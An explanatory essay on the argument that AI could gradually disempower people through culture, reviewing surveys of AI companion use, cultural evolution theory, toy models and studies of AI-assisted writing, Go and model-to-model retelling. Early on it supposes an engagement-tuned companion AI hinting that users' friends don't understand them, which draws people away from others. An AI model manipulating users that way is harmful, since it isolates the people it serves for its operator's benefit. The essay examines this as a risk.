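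In this account, AI can take several roles in communication between people. As a curator, it selects which articles and songs reach someone. As an interpreter, it summarizes a book or explains what a politician meant. As a companion, it is one of the voices a person picks up jokes and opinions from. Probably its least familiar role is as the audience. The operators of The Wire by Acutus already had an AI audience in mind. If most of a writer's readers are machines, the writer can succeed without pleasing many people.

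AI systems in these roles can also pass material to one another without a person in between. One system writes an article, another summarizes it, a third uses the summary to answer a question, and a developer trains a fourth on the answer. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, one of the paper's six authors, discussed this in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. According to the summary of the interview, cultural transmission from machine to machine will eventually bypass human influence entirely. One possible early sign is Sydney, a 2023 Microsoft chatbot persona, because later models could learn about it from text on the web.

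This argument therefore depends on AI changing culture through communication. If AI systems worked in factories but never wrote, made recommendations or talked to anyone, people might still lose their jobs and political influence, but Section 3's argument about culture would not apply.

This can happen without any of the systems intending it. A company that runs a companion app might test small changes to the companion's personality and keep the ones that bring users back. A companion that occasionally hints that the user's friends don't really understand them might do well in these tests. After hundreds of rounds, the company could be selling something that draws people away from their friends, even though nobody there asked for that and the model may have no aim beyond the conversation. The high ratings that Claude users gave to potentially distorting conversations suggest that selecting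 for what users like could favor this kind of behavior.

Intent alignment might help, depending on whose wishes the system serves. A companion trying to do what its user wanted would drop the hints if the user would object to them, but one that served the company might keep them.

### Different winners and a faster contest

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two effects of AI on cultural competition. One is that AI changes which cultural variants spread. If an AI system chooses what people read, the articles its selection method favors will spread. If AI systems are also the readers, a variant can spread even if it doesn't appeal to people or keep them alive.

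AI also speeds up the contest, which could do harm even if people remained the only judges. Suppose people judge diets by trying them, and one bad diet takes five years to make anyone ill. If a new diet comes along every ten years, people find out about the bad one before the next arrives. If AI systems invent, test and advertise a new diet every six months, ten diets will come and go before anyone knows what the first one did. People still choose for themselves, but they have to rely on first impressions, so diets that make a good first impression win. Christiano's whimper story relies on the same difference between quick and slow feedback.

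Evidence for one effect may provide little support for the other. For example, the persuasion experiments show that AI can speed up the search for a convincing message. But a person still decided whether to be convinced, so the experiments don't show that machines have begun to select culture by their own standards.

The remedies differ too. A rule that human editors must choose what a newspaper publishes would help keep people as the judges, but it wouldn't give the editors five years to find out whether a diet was safe. AI can also speed up some checking, as it did when it debunked conspiracy theories within days of an assassination. It is less clear how AI could shorten the wait for an illness that takes years to appear.

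### Why people would let it happen

The argument also depends on people adopting AI for these purposes, and Kulveit and colleagues describe three pressures to do so. The simplest is that AI makes companionship and advice abundant. A good friend has to work, sleep and see other friends, and a good teacher has many other pupils, while an AI system is available at any hour and doesn't get bored.

Many young people already use AI for advice and companionship. A Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, published in November 2026, found that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes a separate survey in 11 countries by Young Life,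 a Christian youth organization, which found that more than a third of young people had an AI companion. Most of those who did said it was easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

Adults use AI this way too. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant social or emotional interactions with systems such as ChatGPT. A third of that group, or about 9% of adult internet users, think of the AI as a friend.

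These numbers are large for such a new habit, but they don't show that AI has replaced anyone. About 93% of the young people in Gallup's survey had at least one strong friendship in person. In most countries, users gave their AI companions a middling rating. AI use also varies by country. Almost 40% of young Brazilians use it every day, compared with only 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and Britain, where nearly half had used it no more than a few times in the past month. Users of AI companions were lonelier than other people. Gallup's researchers couldn't tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, AI had made them lonelier, or something else explained both.

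An experiment provides better evidence about cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, spent more time socializing, and met more people face to face. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. The statistical evidence on loneliness is only moderate (the p-value was 0.03 at the end of the break and 0.02 two weeks later), and the changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe would take much longer than two weeks.

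Few of the participants were using AI for company. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and when they couldn't ask ChatGPT, some of them asked another person. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection, compared with 28.8% for practical guidance and 24.4% for seeking information. Surveys about AI friends could therefore be measuring the less important part of the change, because people pass on much of their culture while helping one another with ordinary things. A grandson who phones his grandmother for a recipe may also hear what she thinks of his new job.

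The second pressure is that societies lack established defences against machines that offer affection. They have had a long time to develop laws, customs and warnings about gambling, drink and overfriendly salesmen, but only a few years to develop any for these machines. If a teenager's new boyfriend wanted to talk for six hours a day, her friends would probably say something, but they may have no settled view about a chatbot. Gallup's figures are consistent with this. Almost half of the young Australians with AI friends called the relationship high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. That might reflect unsettled norms, although people in different countries may also expect different things from a chatbot.

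Davidson argues that people will understand gradual disempowerment much better once it has begun and will be able to respond as problems appear. He sees this as a reason to leave much of the work until later. This is a good argument if culture changes slowly, but it is weaker if AI speeds up cultural change, because people might work out how to handle one kind of AI companion only after most users had moved on to another.

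The third pressure comes from network effects. The more people do something, the more others lose by not doing it. If seven of eight friends let their AI assistants arrange their holidays, the eighth has to use one too or keep asking what has been decided. A songwriter who works without AI may find that listeners now expect a new song every morning with their own names in it.

Neither these surveys nor the experiment measures network effects. The experiment changed the behaviour of individuals but not of their friends, so participants could still find people to help them. If everyone a person knew had got used to asking AI, and had become worse at helping or less willing to help, giving up AI alone might leave that person without help. Researchers could test this by assigning whole groups of friends, or whole schools, to go without AI together.

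### Relative and absolute loss of culture

In the relative form of cultural disempowerment, people still sing, argue and tell stories, but AI systems make most of the culture around them, and other AI systems provide most of the response. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which survive within a much larger society where other people shape the mainstream culture. Someone can keep speaking their community's language and holding its ceremonies, but still need another language to see a doctor or argue in court.

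The comparison describes the outcome better than how it would come about. Settlers and governments took Indigenous land by force, and sent many Indigenous children to boarding schools that punished them for speaking their own languages. Relative disempowerment requires no such coercion. The comparison may also be too hopeful, because the dominant culture in North America is still human, so an Indigenous writer can learn it, criticize it and sometimes change it. People might not be able to do that with a culture that changed hourly and consisted mostly of messages between machines.

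The loss of human carriers matters most in the absolute form of disempowerment, in which people can no longer protect themselves from the culture around them. An ideology that requires its followers to stop eating, or to give everything they own to machines, has always been self-limiting, because its followers die or go broke and other people see what happened to them. If AI systems can adopt an ideology, argue for it and act on it, it can keep spreading without human followers, no matter how badly people fare.

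Duvenaud gave Wiblin an example of how this could look. A few families live in great luxury on an acre of land, having opted out of an economy that machines run. Eventually land or energy becomes scarce, and the rest of society starts to regard the families as "criminally decadent", because the same resources could support perhaps millions of virtual beings that it considers morally superior. The machines, and any people who agree with them, come to think it is selfish to keep the families alive, even if they don't hate anyone.

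That view could do harm only if those who held it controlled something, such as land, courts or power stations, so culture alone would probably not be enough for absolute disempowerment. Whether people would lose control of those things depends on the economy and the state. Relative disempowerment requires less, because AI could come to dominate music and conversation without owning anything.

Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the story, in which people gradually come to believe that AI ought to inherit the future because this belief lets them feel good about profiting from AI. He found it coherent but unlikely on such a scale, partly because cultures have often changed radically as the older generation died, and he doesn't expect this generation to die off. One of the paper's co-authors replied that old people usually lose most of their influence long before they die, as they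 stop working and lose touch, and that the paper predicts the same for nearly everyone. The co-author added that mass immigration can also change a culture quickly, and that spending more and more time with a huge number of AI systems would have a similar effect.

### Supply, demand and who sets the taste

Duvenaud told Wiblin that his analysis of these matters was amateurish, and that he hoped it would provoke sociologists, historians and economists to do better. Davidson's review was an early attempt to find exactly where the cultural argument was weak.

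Davidson accepts that an old constraint on culture will lapse once nobody needs human labour, and he agrees that this makes cultural evolution more frightening. He points out, though, that Section 3 is mostly about supply. AI systems may well produce nearly everything people read and watch, but if people still have most of the money, they will decide what is worth producing. He expects some people to fall for products that exploit their weaknesses, as he thinks they already do with TikTok. He predicts that they will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy the people who choose more wisely and flourish. He thinks an ideology in favour of human extinction would fail for the same reason, since people have strong instincts against dying and would have the wealth to act on them. He doesn't consider this argument conclusive, and he thinks very anti-human cultures could evolve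 if people had already lost their wealth and legal protection.

Kulveit replied that this treats people's preferences as if they came from outside culture, when culture largely creates them. On this view, whoever produces most of the culture also strongly influences what people demand. His example was Elon Musk. Anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan often influence right-wing American discussion on Twitter, and Kulveit thinks they influence what Musk believes, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people running them. Davidson answered that Musk is still exceptionally productive, and that an idea that kept him on his phone all day wouldn't have spread by selection. He added that people will own the AI systems that produce culture.

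A co-author's answer to the point about ownership seems right. People already produce clickbait for money, and a company that makes it with AI will have human shareholders who want it to outdo its competitors. Each shareholder might dislike the result as a reader and still profit from it as an owner, so owning shares doesn't give anybody much say over the culture the company produces.

Davidson's main argument is harder to answer because it describes the same process as the valley example, in which people see that their neighbours are doing better and copy them. That process could well continue after culture no longer depends on human workers. But it requires some neighbours who live differently, and harm that people can see and trace to its cause. Even with thousands of survey responses, Gallup's researchers couldn't say whether AI companions were making people lonelier, and a teenager comparing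 two friends has much less evidence.

Another commenter on Davidson's review compared the situation to the French monarchy. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, even though he was hostile to it, because he was much wittier than anyone on its own side. Wit was scarce then, but advanced AI might make it so plentiful that groups on the side of humanity could pay for only 1% of all content and still be as entertaining as the groups on the side of AI behind the other 99%. People would then choose whichever message they preferred. This is a good reason to doubt that the volume of machine-made culture alone would determine which side people choose, but it depends on the 1% reaching its audience. A reader whose AI assistant picks the day's reading may never find out that it exists.

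## Testing the argument against cultural evolution theory

In the valley where half the households stop boiling their water, the harmful belief fades because it can survive only in people. Kulveit and colleagues think competition between whole communities has similarly limited how much harm a culture could do, because customs that badly weakened a community typically disappeared when it lost out to its rivals. They cite Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who have built mathematical models of cultural change since the 1980s.

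Boyd and Richerson's theory supports the claim about individual carriers better than the claim about communities. Competition between communities is probably too slow to explain why most people can live with the culture they have now. Some researchers also think human minds filter out many harmful ideas before anyone suffers from them.

### Copying, inventing and surviving

Boyd and Richerson treat culture as a second system of inheritance alongside genes. *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2002) describes several processes that determine which cultural variants become common.

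Biased transmission means that people copy selectively. They may try a practice and keep it if it works, or follow a rule of thumb such as copying the successful, the prestigious or the majority. People also invent things on purpose, so new cultural variants are less random than genetic mutations.

Natural selection affects culture too, because some carriers live longer or teach more people than others. It can act on individuals, as in the valley, or on groups, since a village whose customs settle quarrels may outlast one that feuds. Richerson and colleagues think selection between groups is much more important for culture than for genes. A migrant keeps the same genes in a new village but often takes up the local customs, so villages can stay culturally different even when people move between them.

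Under the theory, the variants that spread most can still be bad for people. People copy their peers as well as their parents, so a habit can spread through a population much faster than it harms anyone. Richerson and colleagues accept that selection can therefore favour harmful variants, which some writers call selfish memes. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* compares their spread to that of a virus.

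In much of this literature, "harmful" also has the technical meaning of "maladaptive", which describes practices that make people less likely to survive and have children. A preference for small families is maladaptive in this sense, although many people with small families are glad to have them.

*Does biology constrain culture* (Rogers 1988) describes a more reassuring argument from some biologists. If learning from others tended to reduce people's reproductive success, they argue, natural selection would have altered or destroyed the capacity for it. But this argument is only about culture's average effect, so learning from others could be very useful overall even if one tradition in ten were ruinous. The argument also doesn't carry over to language models, which don't come from a long line of ancestors that survived only if their ideas were good for people. Developers may remove models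 that spread harmful ideas, but then people are steering culture on purpose.

### Selection and transmission in the Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that divides any evolutionary change into two parts. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, applies it to songs. Let z be some trait of a person's songs, such as their length, and let w be that person's cultural fitness, meaning how many learners he or she influences. With w̄ as the average fitness, the equation is:

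change in mean trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures selection. It is positive if singers with longer songs attract more learners and negative if they attract fewer. The other term, the transmission term, measures how songs change as people pass them on. Here Δz is the difference in length between a learner's song and the song he or she learned from, and E is an average over all the singers, with w giving more weight to those with more learners.

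For example, suppose one singer's song has four phrases and another's has eight, so the average is six. The singer with the short song has one pupil, and the singer with the long song has three. If the pupils copied perfectly, one would sing four phrases and three would sing eight, for an average of seven, so selection adds one phrase. But suppose every pupil forgets two phrases. The transmission term is then minus two, and the average falls from six to five even though people prefer to learn from singers with long songs.

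Nettle simulated something similar with 1,000 singers over 20 generations. He looked at how predictable the songs were, because predictable songs are easier to learn. In one simulation, learners preferred teachers with simple songs and copied them accurately on average. In another, they chose teachers at random and made the songs slightly simpler. In the third, they preferred teachers with complex songs but forgot some of the details. Songs became simpler in all three, and the graphs of average complexity looked almost identical.

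This makes it hard to infer the safeguard from history. Most known cultures are at least survivable, but that doesn't show that selection made them so. People might instead have softened dangerous ideas as they passed them on, without any community having to fail.

Experiments suggest that transmission can change culture substantially without selection. In some, one person reads a story and retells it, a second person retells that version, and so on down a chain. Each person has exactly one learner, so selection is impossible. According to Nettle, the story often bears little relation to the original within a few retellings, and the changes go in consistent directions. In similar experiments, grammatical regularity and some common features of musical rhythm appeared without the researchers obviously building them in. Selection can matter as well. In one study, people were more likely to choose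 disgusting stories to read, and their retellings were also biased towards disgusting content.

The Price equation only divides up a change that has already happened, so it can't predict the next one. It also requires knowing who learned from whom, but when two colleagues argue by email until they both change their minds, neither is the other's cultural parent. This problem may be worse for a language model, whose answer depends slightly on each of an enormous number of texts. Researchers might be able to measure how culture changed after AI arrived without having a good way to tell how much of the change came from selection.

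### When harm helps an idea spread

A simple model shows what the argument about AI needs. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from data.

Suppose each cultural variant has a harmfulness, h, and that more harmful variants are more catching. A diet that promises faster weight loss might attract more people and also make them more ill. The variant spreads at a rate of 2√h, so extra harm helps it spread, but by less and less. The harm also costs the variant carriers, because people who fall ill stop promoting the diet. Only human carriers suffer this cost. If AI systems do a share s of the transmission, then:

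net growth = 2√h − (1 − s)h

The fastest-growing variant has a harmfulness of h = 1/(1 − s)², the point at which a little more harm would add as much spread as it removed. If people do all the transmission, this harmfulness is 1. If AI does half, it is 4, and if AI does 90%, it is 100. At 90%, only a tenth of the carriers are people, but the average harm per carrier, counting the machines, is still 10, compared with 1 when people do all the transmission.

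This seems to confirm what Kulveit and colleagues fear, but it assumes that AI systems pass on harmful variants as readily as harmless ones. If AI systems instead filter out harm with strength k, the peak moves to h = 1/((1 − s) + sk)². At k = 1, harm holds a variant back as much among machines as among people, and at k = 2 it holds the variant back twice as much.

| Share of transmission through AI | No filter | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
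|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 4 | 1.78 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 100 | 3.31 | 1 | 0.28 |

If AI's filter is as strong as the human one (strength 1), AI's share of the transmission makes no difference, and if the filter is stronger, a larger share makes the winning variants less harmful. Even a filter half as strong as the human one reduces the peak from 100 to about 3.3, so the most alarming figure depends on AI systems having almost no filter against harm.

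A real filter would work only on harm it could detect. If AI systems filtered out only obvious harm, the column with no filter would still describe subtly harmful variants. The AI auditor that Das and colleagues tested had this weakness when goals were less obviously harmful. Not every AI company would want a filter, either, since one that sold the diet might well prefer a model without it.

The result also depends on harm helping a variant spread. If harmful and harmless diets spread equally easily, the harmless diet would have the highest net growth as long as people did any of the transmission. AI would still weaken the penalty for harm. With 90% of transmission through AI, a harmful diet would lose ground only a tenth as fast as it would if people did all the transmission, so it could do damage for much longer.

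Even when harm makes a variant more contagious, the results depend on how far that effect continues. The peak of 100, with 90% of transmission through AI, assumes that more harm always makes a variant more contagious. The peak drops to 4 if harm beyond that level makes the variant no more contagious.

Evidence on this assumption is mixed. In the conspiracy experiments, being false didn't seem to give a theory much of an advantage, but Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs or decisions. Whether harm helps an idea spread probably varies a lot between kinds of culture. For example, outrage seems more likely to help spread a political rumour than a recipe.

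### How long competition between groups takes

In the model, harm affects individual carriers. Kulveit and colleagues also rely on competition between groups. *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection*, by Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), is the best-known attempt to measure how fast this competition works. They collected records of warfare between clans in New Guinea, which often went extinct.

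According to Turchin's summary in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, between 1.6% and 31.3% of clans disappeared in each 25-year generation, depending on the ethnic group, with a median of 16.7%. Clans typically disappeared because they lost a war and most of their members went to live with relatives in other clans, and seldom because everyone died.

Even at these rates, selection takes centuries. Suppose 90% of clans have a harmful custom, clans with the custom disappear at the median rate, and clans without it never disappear. The surviving clans of both kinds split to fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The share of clans with the custom would then take about 24 generations, or 600 years, to fall to 10%. At the highest rate in the data it would take about 290 years, and at the lowest about 6,800. Real selection would probably be slower, because clans also lose wars for reasons unrelated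 to the custom.

It isn't clear that these extinctions removed harmful customs. Richerson and colleagues acknowledge that the New Guinea records contain little information about which cultural variants would have gained from the extinctions. They think the Nuer and the Dinka, two cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan, are a more informative case. Nuer marriage payments helped maintain larger tribes, which could field more fighters, and the Nuer expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Many Dinka lineages survived and joined Nuer tribes.

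Turchin, who thinks warfare between groups was the main force behind the rise of large states, doubts that New Guinea shows much selection between cultures. The clans that fought one another mostly belonged to the same ethnolinguistic group, so a clan's defeat would have had little effect on the customs it shared with its enemies. New Guinea also has more than 1,000 languages, which suggests that whole cultures rarely replaced one another there.

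Groups can also change without war, by imitation. *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (Boyd and Richerson, 2002) presents a model in which norms that benefit a group spread quickly under plausible conditions because people imitate others. This could happen within a lifetime. But people must be able to see that another group is doing better and be free to copy it, so the model supports Davidson's reply to Kulveit and colleagues more than it supports the claim about communities failing.

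The slow pace of competition between groups weakens the argument that AI will remove an important protection. If this competition takes several centuries to remove one harmful custom, it can't have tested much of the culture that came with radio, which is only about a century old. People have mostly coped with that culture anyway, so either something else protected them or they were lucky. Losing a protection that takes 600 years to work would also make little difference in the first few decades.

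Selection among individual carriers can be much faster when the harm to them is extreme, as it is with the self-destructive ideologies that worry Kulveit and colleagues most. AI could remove the protection that this selection provides.

### Harmful customs that last

Even where groups do compete, the winning culture may be bad for the people in it. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, is sceptical of much of this theory but is certain that some cultural groups have displaced others, as when farming replaced hunting and gathering. According to Clarke, farming made groups stronger but their members less healthy.

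This also suggests that if AI took over most work and fighting, groups might continue to compete, but the competition would favour those with the best machines. A group could then neglect its people without becoming weaker.

Punishment can keep a harmful custom in place. If everyone in a group punishes people who break a rule, and also punishes those who won't help punish them, then obeying is in each person's interest whatever the rule is. In Boyd and Richerson's models, almost any behaviour can become stable this way. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, partly because a girl with unbound feet had worse chances of marrying well. The practice crippled millions of women, but Chinese society did not collapse because of it. Competition between groups left the custom in place until people deliberately ended it. It died out mainly in the first half of the twentieth century,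 after reformers had campaigned against it and governments had banned it.

Tasmania may be an example of harm that lasted much longer. Henrich (2004) argues that Tasmanians lost useful skills over thousands of years after rising seas cut them off from the Australian mainland. In his model, learners try to copy the most skilled person but usually do a little worse. Skills can still improve in a large population, because somebody is likely to do better, but they may decline in a small, isolated one. In terms of the Price equation, this decline happens when losses in transmission outweigh selection for the best toolmakers. Scholars disagree about whether the changes in Tasmania left people worse off.

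If Henrich is right, isolation also mattered because there were no better-equipped neighbours nearby to copy or lose to. The covariance in the Price equation is proportional to how much the trait varies, so selection between groups can't remove a custom that every group shares, however harmful it is. People in many countries already consult the same few AI models. If this made their cultures more alike, it would weaken competition between groups even if those groups still consisted entirely of people. Personalized AI might instead make individuals more different from one another, but differences within groups don't contribute to selection between groups.

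*Human cultures are primarily adaptive at the group level* takes a more favourable view of group selection but allows for many exceptions, including chance changes and traits that suited an earlier environment. It recommends testing the explanations for each trait separately. That seems sensible, and it means group selection is hard to rely on as a general safeguard.

Smith's main objection is that people don't accept their group's norms as passively as some versions of the theory require. He finds little evidence that people conform to the majority when deciding whether to cooperate. In some economic games, players copied whoever earned the most, and cooperation fell because the highest earners were the most selfish. People also don't always live by the norms they profess. The Mukogodo of Kenya say they prefer sons, but parents invest more in daughters, who have better marriage prospects.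 Smith thinks individuals and groups evaluate norms and reshape them to suit their own interests when they can.

This is partly reassuring about AI. If people reject harmful customs because they see the harm, those customs can end without the community failing first. This protection depends on people being able to judge their own interests and act on them. AI could weaken it in the ways Christiano describes, or by making it harder to opt out, but it wouldn't disappear merely because machines could also carry ideas.

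### When machines rebuild ideas

Unlike Boyd and Richerson, the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the cognitive scientist Olivier Morin think people seldom copy ideas from one another. On their view, known as cultural attraction theory, people notice part of what someone says or does and reconstruct the rest from their own memories, expectations and purposes. People who repeat a joke, for example, rarely remember the exact words, so they make up a version that leads to the same point.

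If most people reconstruct an idea in the same direction, its versions will move towards a common form, which cultural attraction theorists call an attractor. This movement appears in the transmission term of the Price equation. Nettle similarly thinks the comparison with genes has led researchers to overestimate selection. Genes are usually copied accurately whatever they contain, whereas people remember some kinds of content much better than others. Morin and Nettle have also worked on a shared framework in which both sides could state their disagreement. *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, by El Mouden, André and colleagues, uses the Price equation to define fitness and selection for culture.

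Cultural attraction suggests a different safeguard from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. Nettle points out that human minds evolved under natural selection, so people may tend to change outlandish practices into ones that are better for survival. If a preacher told followers to fast until they died, many might reinterpret this as a day without food, and the dangerous version would become rare even if nobody had tried it.

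Human minds don't always make ideas safer, and the disgusting stories show that people can also pull culture towards things that merely grab their attention. But to the extent that this safeguard exists, it works within a few retellings, so it could protect people from new ideas when competition between clans could not. It would also be easier to lose, because AI could remove it just by doing the retelling, without making harmful communities more successful.

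Cultural attraction theory predicts that if machines reconstruct cultural material, culture will move towards the forms they tend to produce. Texts that start out very different should become more alike after passing repeatedly through the same model. The direction of change should depend more on the model than on which text was most popular at first. Some researchers have begun to test this with transmission chains made of language models.

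Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot persona, may be an early example of a machine attractor. Kulveit and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, falls into similar behaviour after only a few lines of prompting. We would expect this if language models could easily reconstruct the persona, but later models could also have learned it from online text about Sydney. Kulveit and colleagues also report that companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent this behaviour, which shows that developers can move some attractors on purpose.

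Machines might not pull culture in a harmful direction. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so they may share many human tendencies, at least until much of their training text comes from other models. A model that makes texts blander and more cautious would weaken a call to violence each time it summarized one. But if a company trained a model to win clicks, each version of a story might be slightly angrier than the last.

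When the earlier model includes changes to variants during transmission, those changes can outweigh selection. Suppose equal numbers of carriers hold a variant of harmfulness 1 and a variant of harmfulness 4, and treat net growth as the number of new carriers that each carrier gains in a round. When people do all the transmission, selection reduces the average harm from 2.5 to 2. When AI does 90% of it, selection raises the average to about 2.84. But if carriers also rework the variants so that they become less harmful by 0.5 in each round, the average falls to about 2.34, even with AI doing 90% of the transmission. If the variants instead become more harmful by 0.6 in each round, the average rises to 2.6, even when people do all the transmission.

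So a study that found AI spreading a harmful idea to more readers would provide only half of the evidence needed, because researchers would also have to compare each system's input with its output. How often people take part matters too. Someone who rewrites a story after every machine summary can keep bringing it back towards a version people can accept, but little of the original may be left to recover if that person only sees it after fifty summaries.

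## What studies of machine-made culture have found

Retelling is one of several ways AI might change culture, and researchers have begun to study most of them. Much of this work now uses a framework that Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Machine culture*. They define machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate, and they ask how machines affect variation (which ideas and works exist), transmission (how these pass from one carrier to another) and selection (which become common).

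Most studies of machine-made culture measure change, and a few measure harm. Loss of control is much harder to measure in an experiment, because the researchers can always switch the AI off at the end. A town whose bakers start getting their recipes from a chatbot illustrates the difference. The town's culture has changed if the bread becomes different, and the change has done harm if the bread makes people ill. People have lost control only if they want the old bread back and can't get it, or can no longer judge which bread is better.

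### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for one short story idea or for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories.

Writers who could get five ideas from an AI model wrote stories that readers rated 8.1% more novel and 9% more useful than stories by people who wrote alone. "Useful" here meant roughly that a publisher might want the story. The least creative writers gained the most, and the most creative gained almost nothing. But the stories in each AI group were more like one another, by about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among people who wrote alone. Letting writers ask for five ideas did little to reduce this similarity, because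 all the ideas came from the same model.

*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often confuse novelty, which belongs to a single work, with diversity, which belongs to a population of works. A story about a lighthouse keeper who collects lost voices might seem original to any reader. If 40 writers get that idea from the same model, each may write a more original story than usual, but all 40 stories will have the same premise.

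The difference seems to be larger when AI does all the writing. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes three studies in which essays by people added about two to eight times as much to the overall diversity of ideas as essays by GPT-4. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) finds that diversity falls as more of a population adopts AI. The same paper cites a follow-up study in which people's work remained more alike after they stopped using AI. If this similarity lasted for years, it would be a step from change towards loss of control.

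However, the narrowing depends a lot on how people use AI and what they are rewarded for. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomized trials in which some writers were paid for quality alone and others for originality relative to their peers. The writers paid for originality still used AI but copied less of its text word for word, and as a group they produced more diverse writing.

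Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story on their own and another with ChatGPT the next day. In one group, the AI produced the idea, outline, draft and edits, and the student only accepted or rejected them. These stories were less diverse than those of students who planned the story themselves and then let the AI write it. Readers also found them less interesting than the stories the same students had written without AI, and the students enjoyed the process less. This arrangement saved no more time than the others, so at least in this experiment the students had no good reason to give up control.

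These experiments show that writing with AI changes stories and leaves less variety for readers who like it. They provide little evidence that culture is drifting away from what people want, since in most of these experiments people preferred the stories written with AI. The incentives are more worrying, because each writer benefits from a better story while everyone shares the loss of diversity. A publisher who buys one story at a time also has little reason to pay for a story that differs from all the ones it didn't buy.

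### Why Go players became more original

Professional Go players, by contrast, seem to have become more inventive. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a later Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950. The quality of the moves barely improved for 66 years, then rose sharply once programs of this strength became available. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game.

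Shin and colleagues' figures also show that trying something new came to lower the quality of play much less. Before 2016, moves that departed from earlier games scored about 0.61 points lower on the study's quality index than other moves, after adjusting for differences between players and stages of the game. Afterwards, they scored only about 0.09 points lower.

Memorizing the programs' moves probably doesn't explain all of the players' improvement. About 60% of their moves differed from the program's first choice, and those moves improved too. So did moves made well into the game, when nearly every position is one that no professional has faced before. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that makes it more likely that AI was the cause. Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new programs didn't improve significantly, while players who had access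 did.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found a much smaller effect. He examined 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, concentrating on the first two moves. The mix of openings changed abruptly around 2018, but within a few years it was changing no faster than before AlphaGo. Players in the early 1930s, who had no computers, experimented far more. Both results can be true because Shin and colleagues studied the first 60 moves of each game and their data ended in 2021. AI may have changed how people continue a game much more than how they begin one.

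Beheim's data also give a reason to interpret the studies of writing cautiously. The diversity of openings was lowest in 1996 and 2012, before any program could beat the best players, and the longer decline accompanied a shift from many small groups of players to a few large ones. Culture can become more uniform just because people are better connected, so a loss of diversity after the arrival of AI doesn't prove that AI caused it.

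Several differences between Go programs and language models could explain their different effects. AlphaGo's successor learned without any human games, playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days, so it could find moves outside human tradition. Language models learn mainly to reproduce what people have written. Go players also face opponents who can prepare for predictable play, which may reward originality as Jo and Raghavan's payments did. And everyone agrees on what counts as winning in Go, so a new strategy can't easily spread unless it serves the purpose people already had. People don't agree in this way on what a good story or political argument is for.

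### What happens when machines retell a text

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 1,800 retelling chains with six language models in place of people, starting from 20 human-written texts. They told a model to rephrase a text, continue it or take inspiration from it, gave the result to a fresh copy of the same model, and repeated this for 50 steps. At each step they measured how long, difficult, positive and toxic (rude or disrespectful) the text was.

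To find the attractors, they fitted a line to the results:

value at the end of the chain = I + s × value at the start

Here I and s are estimated from the data. If s is between −1 and 1, and each final text starts a new chain, the values will settle at I/(1 − s). This is the position of the attractor, and 1 − s is its strength. Suppose that for length in words, I is 200 and s is 0.5. A text of 1,000 words would shrink to 700 after one chain and 550 after two, while a text of 100 words would grow to 250 and then 325. Both would approach 400 words. If s were 0, every text would reach the attractor in a single chain. If s were close to 1, most of the difference in length between long and short texts would remain after each chain.

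Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense, although some were weak. Attractors were strongest when models had the most freedom, as when they continued a text instead of rephrasing it. Toxicity quickly fell almost to zero. Changes in other properties depended on the model. For example, GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini tended to lengthen them.

The toxicity result is only partly reassuring about harmful ideas, because the measure detects insults and would miss a polite essay in favour of starving oneself. Tests of a single reply can also mislead. In one comparison, Mistral 7B was less toxic than Llama 3 8B after the first step but much more toxic after nine. A company that chose Mistral based on the first reply would have picked the more toxic model for a system in which models pass text to one another.

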